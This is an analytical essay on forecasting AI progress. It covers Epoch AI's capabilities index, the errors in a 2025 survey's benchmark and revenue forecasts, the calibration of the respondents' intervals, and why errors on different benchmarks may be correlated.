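Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI) combines scores from many benchmarks without needing to know how long tasks take humans. It estimates a capability for every model and a difficulty for every benchmark, choosing the values that best fit all the known scores. The further a model's capability is above a benchmark's difficulty, the higher its expected score. The method is similar to Elo ratings, with benchmarks as the models' opponents. Two models with no benchmarks in common can still be compared if other models' scores link their benchmarks.

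Units on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) have no meaning outside the index, but an ECI forecast implies forecasts for individual benchmarks. In January the index covered 37 benchmarks. The top score was 154, by Gemini 3 Pro, and had been rising by 15.5 points a year. Cotra's median forecast for the end of 2026 was 169, almost exactly what that trend implied. By her calculation, 169 corresponds to about 85% on FrontierMath's first three tiers, although she expected the real score to be nearer 80%. Claude Fable 5 scored 87% on the corrected problems in June.

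Epoch AI reported that Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra had both reached 169 by 23 October, ten weeks before the deadline. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) named the two newer models in its title as the leaders on the index. The final score should therefore be at least 169, and Cotra's forecast will probably turn out slightly too low.

That could change if Epoch AI re-estimates the scores. Epoch fits all the results together, so new data can change a model's score after its release. Lee gives GPT-6 Astra 166 points and Claude Fable 5.1 164 in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, while the October figures are 169 and 166.

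The difference between a top score of 166 and one of 169 matters because the whole forecast rise was 15 points. ARC Prize was already reporting results for GPT-6 Astra in early September, nine and a half months after Google released Gemini 3 Pro. If the top score rose from 154 to 169 in that time, it was growing by about 19 points a year, noticeably faster than the old trend of about 15. If it rose to 166, it was still following that trend. Gemini 3 Pro's score may also have changed, so the proper comparison uses both models' scores from the same edition of the index.

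Progress at one company can also look faster than progress at the frontier. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's finding that Anthropic's scores on the index had risen about twice as fast since October 2025 as before. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI that improves AI.) A company that is catching up with its rivals can double its pace while the top score rises much more slowly.

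Some forecasters convert ECI scores into time horizons to fill the gaps in METR's measurements. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares one such conversion with OpenAI's and Google's data on their own work. The conversion put the 80% horizon at 26.7 hours on 1 September, 133 times OpenAI's central estimate for real research tasks (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about 9 minutes).

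Part of that gap arises because real work is less tidy and well specified than METR's tasks. But the figure converted from the ECI also looks too high for METR's own tasks. A model's 80% horizon is always shorter than its 50% horizon, and in November the longest 50% horizon METR reported for a public model was 27 hours. Checking the LEAP panel's forecast of the 80% horizon will require METR's measurements, because a converted figure could be several times too high.

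## What the cases show together

Respondents to AI Digest's 2025 survey underestimated progress on four of the five benchmarks, although two of those errors were too small to matter. The table uses the figures Epoch AI lists, including the later outcome for OSWorld.

| Benchmark | Start | Median forecast | Outcome | Signed error | Gain ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | +0.7 | 1.02 |
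| SWE-bench Verified | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | −7.1 | 0.78 |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% | +20 | 1.74 |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | +12.6 | 1.35 |
| RE-Bench | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | +0.03 | 1.06 |

Scores on the four percentage tests were an average of about 6.6 points higher than forecast. Misses in opposite directions partly cancel out in that figure, and the average miss regardless of direction was 10 points. Respondents expected the four scores to rise by a total of 133.5 points, and the actual rise was 159.7, about a fifth more. These averages exclude RE-Bench because it uses a different scale.

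Cybench accounts for most of the mean error. The mean for the other three tests is +2.1 points, or −3.2 if OSWorld is also excluded. If the organisers had kept their first figure for OSWorld, 66.3%, the mean for all four would be +5.0.

The gain ratios also depend on whether o3's scores count as the starting point. On FrontierMath, starting from 24% instead of 2% reduces the forecast rise from 38 points to 16 and the actual rise from 38.7 to 16.7. The ratio only rises from 1.02 to 1.04, because the forecast was almost exactly right. On SWE-bench Verified, starting from 71.7% instead of 55% lowers the ratio from 0.78 to 0.56, so the progress respondents expected goes from about a quarter more than occurred to almost 80% more.

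The average of the five ratios changes little, from 1.19 to 1.15. But the 1.15 average includes ratios of 0.56 and 1.74, so it poorly describes how these respondents did on any particular test.

### Interval coverage

Many respondents also gave an 80% interval. The middle column of this table follows from Epoch AI's percentages and totals.

| Benchmark | Valid 80% intervals | Intervals containing the outcome | Coverage |
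|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 149 | 129 | 86.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 146 | 127 | 87.0% |
| Cybench | 130 | 91 | 70.0% |
| OSWorld | 127 | 109 | 85.8% |
| FrontierMath | 132 | 101 | 76.5% |

Altogether, 557 of the 684 intervals (81.4%) contained the outcome. That is very close to 80%, but weaker evidence of good judgement than it looks.

A forecaster is well calibrated if, over many unrelated questions, about 80% of their 80% intervals contain the outcome. Coverage on a single question is a different measure, the share of forecasters whose intervals contain that outcome. Suppose 130 well-calibrated people share the same information and all give the same 80% interval for Cybench. There is an 80% chance that all 130 will be right and a 20% chance that all 130 will be wrong. Coverage will be either 100% or 0%, and neither figure would show that they were badly calibrated.

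Real respondents disagree, so coverage usually falls in between. But the respondents had read the same background material and were forecasting the same number, so an unexpected model release could make most of them wrong together. The 684 intervals therefore test calibration on only five outcomes. Even if those outcomes were unrelated, a perfectly calibrated person would have about a one in four chance of getting three or fewer right.

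Coverage also doesn't measure precision. An interval from 0% to 100% always contains the score but is useless as a forecast. Only 36% to 39% of the people who forecast each benchmark gave a valid interval, and they may have thought harder about their uncertainty than the others.

The OSWorld figure may predate the revised outcome. The Cybench figure is more informative. The Cybench outcome was 20 points above the median forecast, but 70% of the respondents' intervals contained it, so most of them had considered a score above 80% possible.

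Respondents to the same survey also forecast the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. The median forecast was $16 billion and the outcome was $30.4 billion, which only 57.7% of 111 intervals contained. Respondents evidently did not make their intervals so wide that they would contain almost any outcome.

### Comparing the respondents

Epoch AI divided the survey's respondents by when they expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people. Those who expected this by 2030 averaged −0.014 on the benchmark questions, and those who expected it later averaged +0.059. Scores on the public leaderboard, where higher is better, ranged from about −6 to 2. The two groups' medians were also close, at +0.023 and +0.088.

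The p-value for the difference in means was 0.39, meaning that if the two groups were equally good at forecasting, chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 39% of the time. Any real difference between the groups was small compared with the differences between individuals, though this result doesn't prove that the groups were equally good.

Respondents with later dates for human-level machines forecast the benchmarks at least as well as those with earlier dates, so accuracy on these tests gives no reason to prefer the earlier dates. This weakens an argument that the AI Futures Project raised when it reviewed the results. The median respondent expected human-level machines in 2030 and the group was about right on benchmarks, which a naive reading would take as evidence that AI is on course to reach human level in 2030.

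When people answered seems to have mattered more. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project finished 41st of 413 on the leaderboard and eighth among the 138 people who answered before o3. The top 41 therefore included 8 of the 138 early respondents (6%) and 33 of the 275 late ones (12%). Late respondents presumably did better in part because they knew more. The leaderboard also covers the questions about revenue, risk ratings and public concern, so their advantage may not come entirely from the benchmark questions.

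Ajeya Cotra finished third without that advantage, having answered a week before the o3 announcement. Yet she reports that she overestimated progress on nearly every benchmark except FrontierMath. She underestimated revenue, which she expected to grow from about $4.5 billion to $17 billion. It reached about $30.5 billion.

Cotra noted that this was the opposite of the usual complaint, that people underestimate benchmark scores and overestimate how useful AI will be. She thought she had made the usual mistake in earlier years but had not recorded forecasts clear enough to confirm it.

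A year later, her errors appeared to have changed direction. In March 2026, she wrote on Planned Obsolescence that she already thought her January time-horizon forecast was much too low, although METR's November figure turned out close to it. Such a change would be surprising if people had a fixed tendency to be too optimistic or too cautious.

Her two sets of forecasts also used different kinds of measure. Most of the 2025 questions were about percentages, which can't exceed 100%, while a time horizon has no upper limit. A forecaster who expects steady progress can predict too high when scores are already near 100% and too low when a measure keeps doubling.

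LEAP's experts mostly forecast too low. The Forecasting Research Institute linked their underestimate on hard programming-contest problems to its 2022 tournament, where forecasters had also underestimated language models. The link is plausible, but the two studies had different participants, tests and deadlines, so they don't establish that experts have a constant bias.

### Four differences that occur together

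AI Digest's volunteers and LEAP's experts answered questions about different tests, at different times, and with different amounts of time left before the deadline. Any of these differences could account for a difference in their errors, so the comparison doesn't show that the volunteers have overcome a bias that the experts still have.

FrontierMath is the only benchmark on which both groups forecast scores, but they forecast them for different dates. AI Digest asked volunteers around the end of 2024 to predict scores for the end of 2025, while LEAP asked experts in mid-2025 to predict scores for 2030. We don't know what either group would have predicted for the other's date.

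Comparisons within a single question are more useful. On FrontierMath, AI Digest's early and late respondents forecast the same test for the same date and answered at most seven weeks apart, yet their medians differed by about 40 points. The two groups were made up of different people, and nobody assigned them to answer early or late, but the gap would very likely have been much smaller without o3.

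When ten people had forecast on Metaculus's copy of the OSWorld question, the middle half of their combined forecast ran from 62.3% to 80.1%. The outcome of 72.6% was near the centre of that range, while the median of 60% in AI Digest's survey was below it. In June 2025, with eleven forecasters, the Metaculus range was almost the same, from 62.9% to 82.3%. The test and deadline were the same as in the survey, so either the people or their chance to revise their answers must explain the difference. With so few forecasters, one or two unusually good ones might account for it.

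Manifold prices from late in the year show that a shorter horizon helps but doesn't guarantee a small error. In *What will be the best performance on SWE-bench Verified*, traders gave a 59% chance to the correct range, 75% to 85%, though they still gave a 36% chance to a score of 85% or more. On FrontierMath, Manifold's traders were far too pessimistic with two months left.

To separate these influences, an organiser would have to ask several kinds of people about the same tests on the same day. Some tests would need low starting scores and others high ones, and the questions would need both near and distant deadlines. LEAP already surveys several groups together and could repeat its questions. But its results so far can't supply what AI Digest's survey lacks, because nobody asked LEAP's panel all five of that survey's questions at the end of 2024.

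### Why the errors differed

The choice of respondents probably explains some of the pattern. AI Digest's volunteers expected very fast progress, which fits their overprediction on SWE-bench Verified, and LEAP's more cautious experts forecast scores that were too low on contest problems. But the volunteers erred in both directions, which excessive enthusiasm or caution can't explain. Their forecasts were 20 points too low on Cybench and almost 13 points too low on OSWorld, and they underestimated revenue by almost half. They also expected public concern about AI to rise much further than it did. The median respondent predicted that 2% of Americans would call computers or technological change the country's most important problem, and the outcome was 0.625%.

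The starting score's distance from the ceiling, which limits how far a forecast can miss in each direction, fits several cases better. SWE-bench Verified had the highest starting score in the survey and was the only case where the forecast was too high. LEAP's experts on contest problems and the volunteers who forecast FrontierMath before o3 both started from scores below 10%, and their forecasts were far too low.

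FrontierMath also provides the clearest exception. Respondents who knew about o3 started from 24%, which left plenty of room for improvement, yet their forecasts were about 10 points too high. RE-Bench doesn't fit the pattern well either. Its practical maximum was far above the starting score, but the median forecast was nearly right.

Comparing odds instead of percentages reduces the effect of the ceiling. The actual odds of solving a task were 2.8 times the forecast odds on Cybench and 1.8 times the forecast odds on OSWorld. The error on SWE-bench Verified was almost as large as the one on OSWorld but in the other direction, with forecast odds 1.7 times the actual odds. On FrontierMath, the two differed by about 3%. The forecasts were still too low on average, so the ceiling affects the size of the errors but doesn't explain their direction.

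Human scores may have influenced respondents much as a ceiling would. Binksmith and colleagues noticed that forecasters expected AI to close most of the gap with people on both OSWorld and RE-Bench. Forecasters expected AI to cover 74% of the distance to the students' average on OSWorld and 75% of the distance to the best of eight human attempts on RE-Bench. AI then closed 79% of the gap on RE-Bench and all of it on OSWorld. If respondents treated the students' 72.4% as a stopping point, that would help explain why their OSWorld forecast was too low. The tasks allowed higher scores, and agents had reached about 90% by the following summer. However, the similarity between the two expected shares may be a coincidence.

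OpenAI's announcement of o3 during the survey explains the FrontierMath forecasts very well. Early respondents had no reason to expect o3's score, and late respondents expected another large jump. On SWE-bench Verified, some respondents started from an o3 score that the organisers did not accept. But Cotra made her forecasts before the announcement and still overestimated scores on most benchmarks, so the announcement can't have been the only cause of high forecasts. The two largest errors were also on Cybench and OSWorld, where respondents had no new o3 score to react to.

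The timing of a release within a survey also matters. OpenAI announced o3 with a month left in AI Digest's survey, so most respondents had time to raise their forecasts, and some raised them too far. The results that exceeded LEAP's forecasts came just after its fourth wave closed and three days before its eighth ended. News this late mostly makes existing forecasts look too low, because few people are left to respond to it.

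The choice of which score to record clearly mattered for OSWorld, where a revised figure doubled the forecast error. Traders in the matching Manifold market gave an 83% chance to the range from 70% to 80%, which proved correct, and a 7% chance to the range that contained the organisers' first figure. A median forecast of 66% would have been almost exactly right by the first figure and more than six points too low by the revised one.

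Faulty tests also lowered scores on SWE-bench Verified and FrontierMath, so forecasts that matched or exceeded those scores may still have underestimated AI's ability. But the way scores were recorded can't explain the error on Cybench, because the task Anthropic left out hardly affected the score and unpublished results could only have raised it.

No single explanation covers all five tests. The o3 announcement explains most of what happened on FrontierMath. On SWE-bench Verified, the most likely causes are an invalid starting score and faulty tasks. On OSWorld, developers overcame the models' poor visual perception faster than many respondents expected, and on Cybench, respondents seem to have put too much weight on how hard the tasks were. Each cause is specific to one test, so these causes are little help in predicting whether the same people will forecast too high or too low on the next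 one.

### Five results from one year

The mean error of +6.6 points is compatible with a moderate bias in either direction. If the four percentage tests were a random sample of unrelated tests, the standard error of the mean would be about 6 points, and with only four results the 95% confidence interval would run from about −13 to +26. The directions of the errors are also inconclusive, because at least four of five would be positive about 19% of the time even if underprediction and overprediction were equally likely.

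Even that calculation is too generous, because a better general model tends to raise several scores together. Epoch AI describes scores on OSWorld and FrontierMath as quite strongly correlated with those on the other three tests, perhaps because all five partly measure the same general ability. Its capabilities index, which includes SWE-bench Verified, OSWorld and Cybench, relies on such correlations.

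Binksmith and colleagues found that most answers were positively correlated across questions, so people who gave a high forecast on one test tended to give high forecasts on others. If the survey had attracted a few dozen more optimists, several of the medians would probably have risen together.

Forecast errors provide less evidence when they are correlated. If n errors have an average correlation of r, their mean is about as uncertain as the mean of n / (1 + (n − 1) × r) independent errors. Five tests with a correlation of 0.5 are therefore worth about 1.7 independent tests, and five with a correlation of 0.2 are worth about 2.8. Nobody has measured r for forecast errors. It may be well below the correlation between scores, since some forecasts for 2025 were too high and others too low, but it would have to be close to zero for the survey to count as five separate tests.

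The same few releases also determined several of the outcomes. Gemini 3 Pro determined the outcome on RE-Bench, Claude Opus 4.5 determined the one on Cybench and contributed to the OSWorld record, and GPT-5.2 probably determined the one on FrontierMath. All of these results came in the last seven weeks of 2025. If they had come two months later, several forecasts that looked accurate or too low would have looked too high.

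A somewhat slower year would have had a similar effect. If all four percentage scores had risen 16% less, the mean error would have been about zero. If they had risen 25% less, it would have been about −3 points, and the forecasts would have been slightly too high on average. One year's results are not enough to tell whether the group habitually expects too little progress or forecast sensibly for a year that happened to be fast.

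Comparing the 2025 forecasts with those from the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament gives only weak evidence about whether forecasters' judgement improved, because different people made the 2022 forecasts, looking further ahead and before ChatGPT was released. If the AI Digest volunteers had forecast the same kinds of test every year since 2022, a fall in their average error would be better evidence of improvement. AI Digest's 2026 survey adds a second year, but it replaces most of the old tests with harder ones or composite measures, so even a clear change in the errors could come from the new questions.
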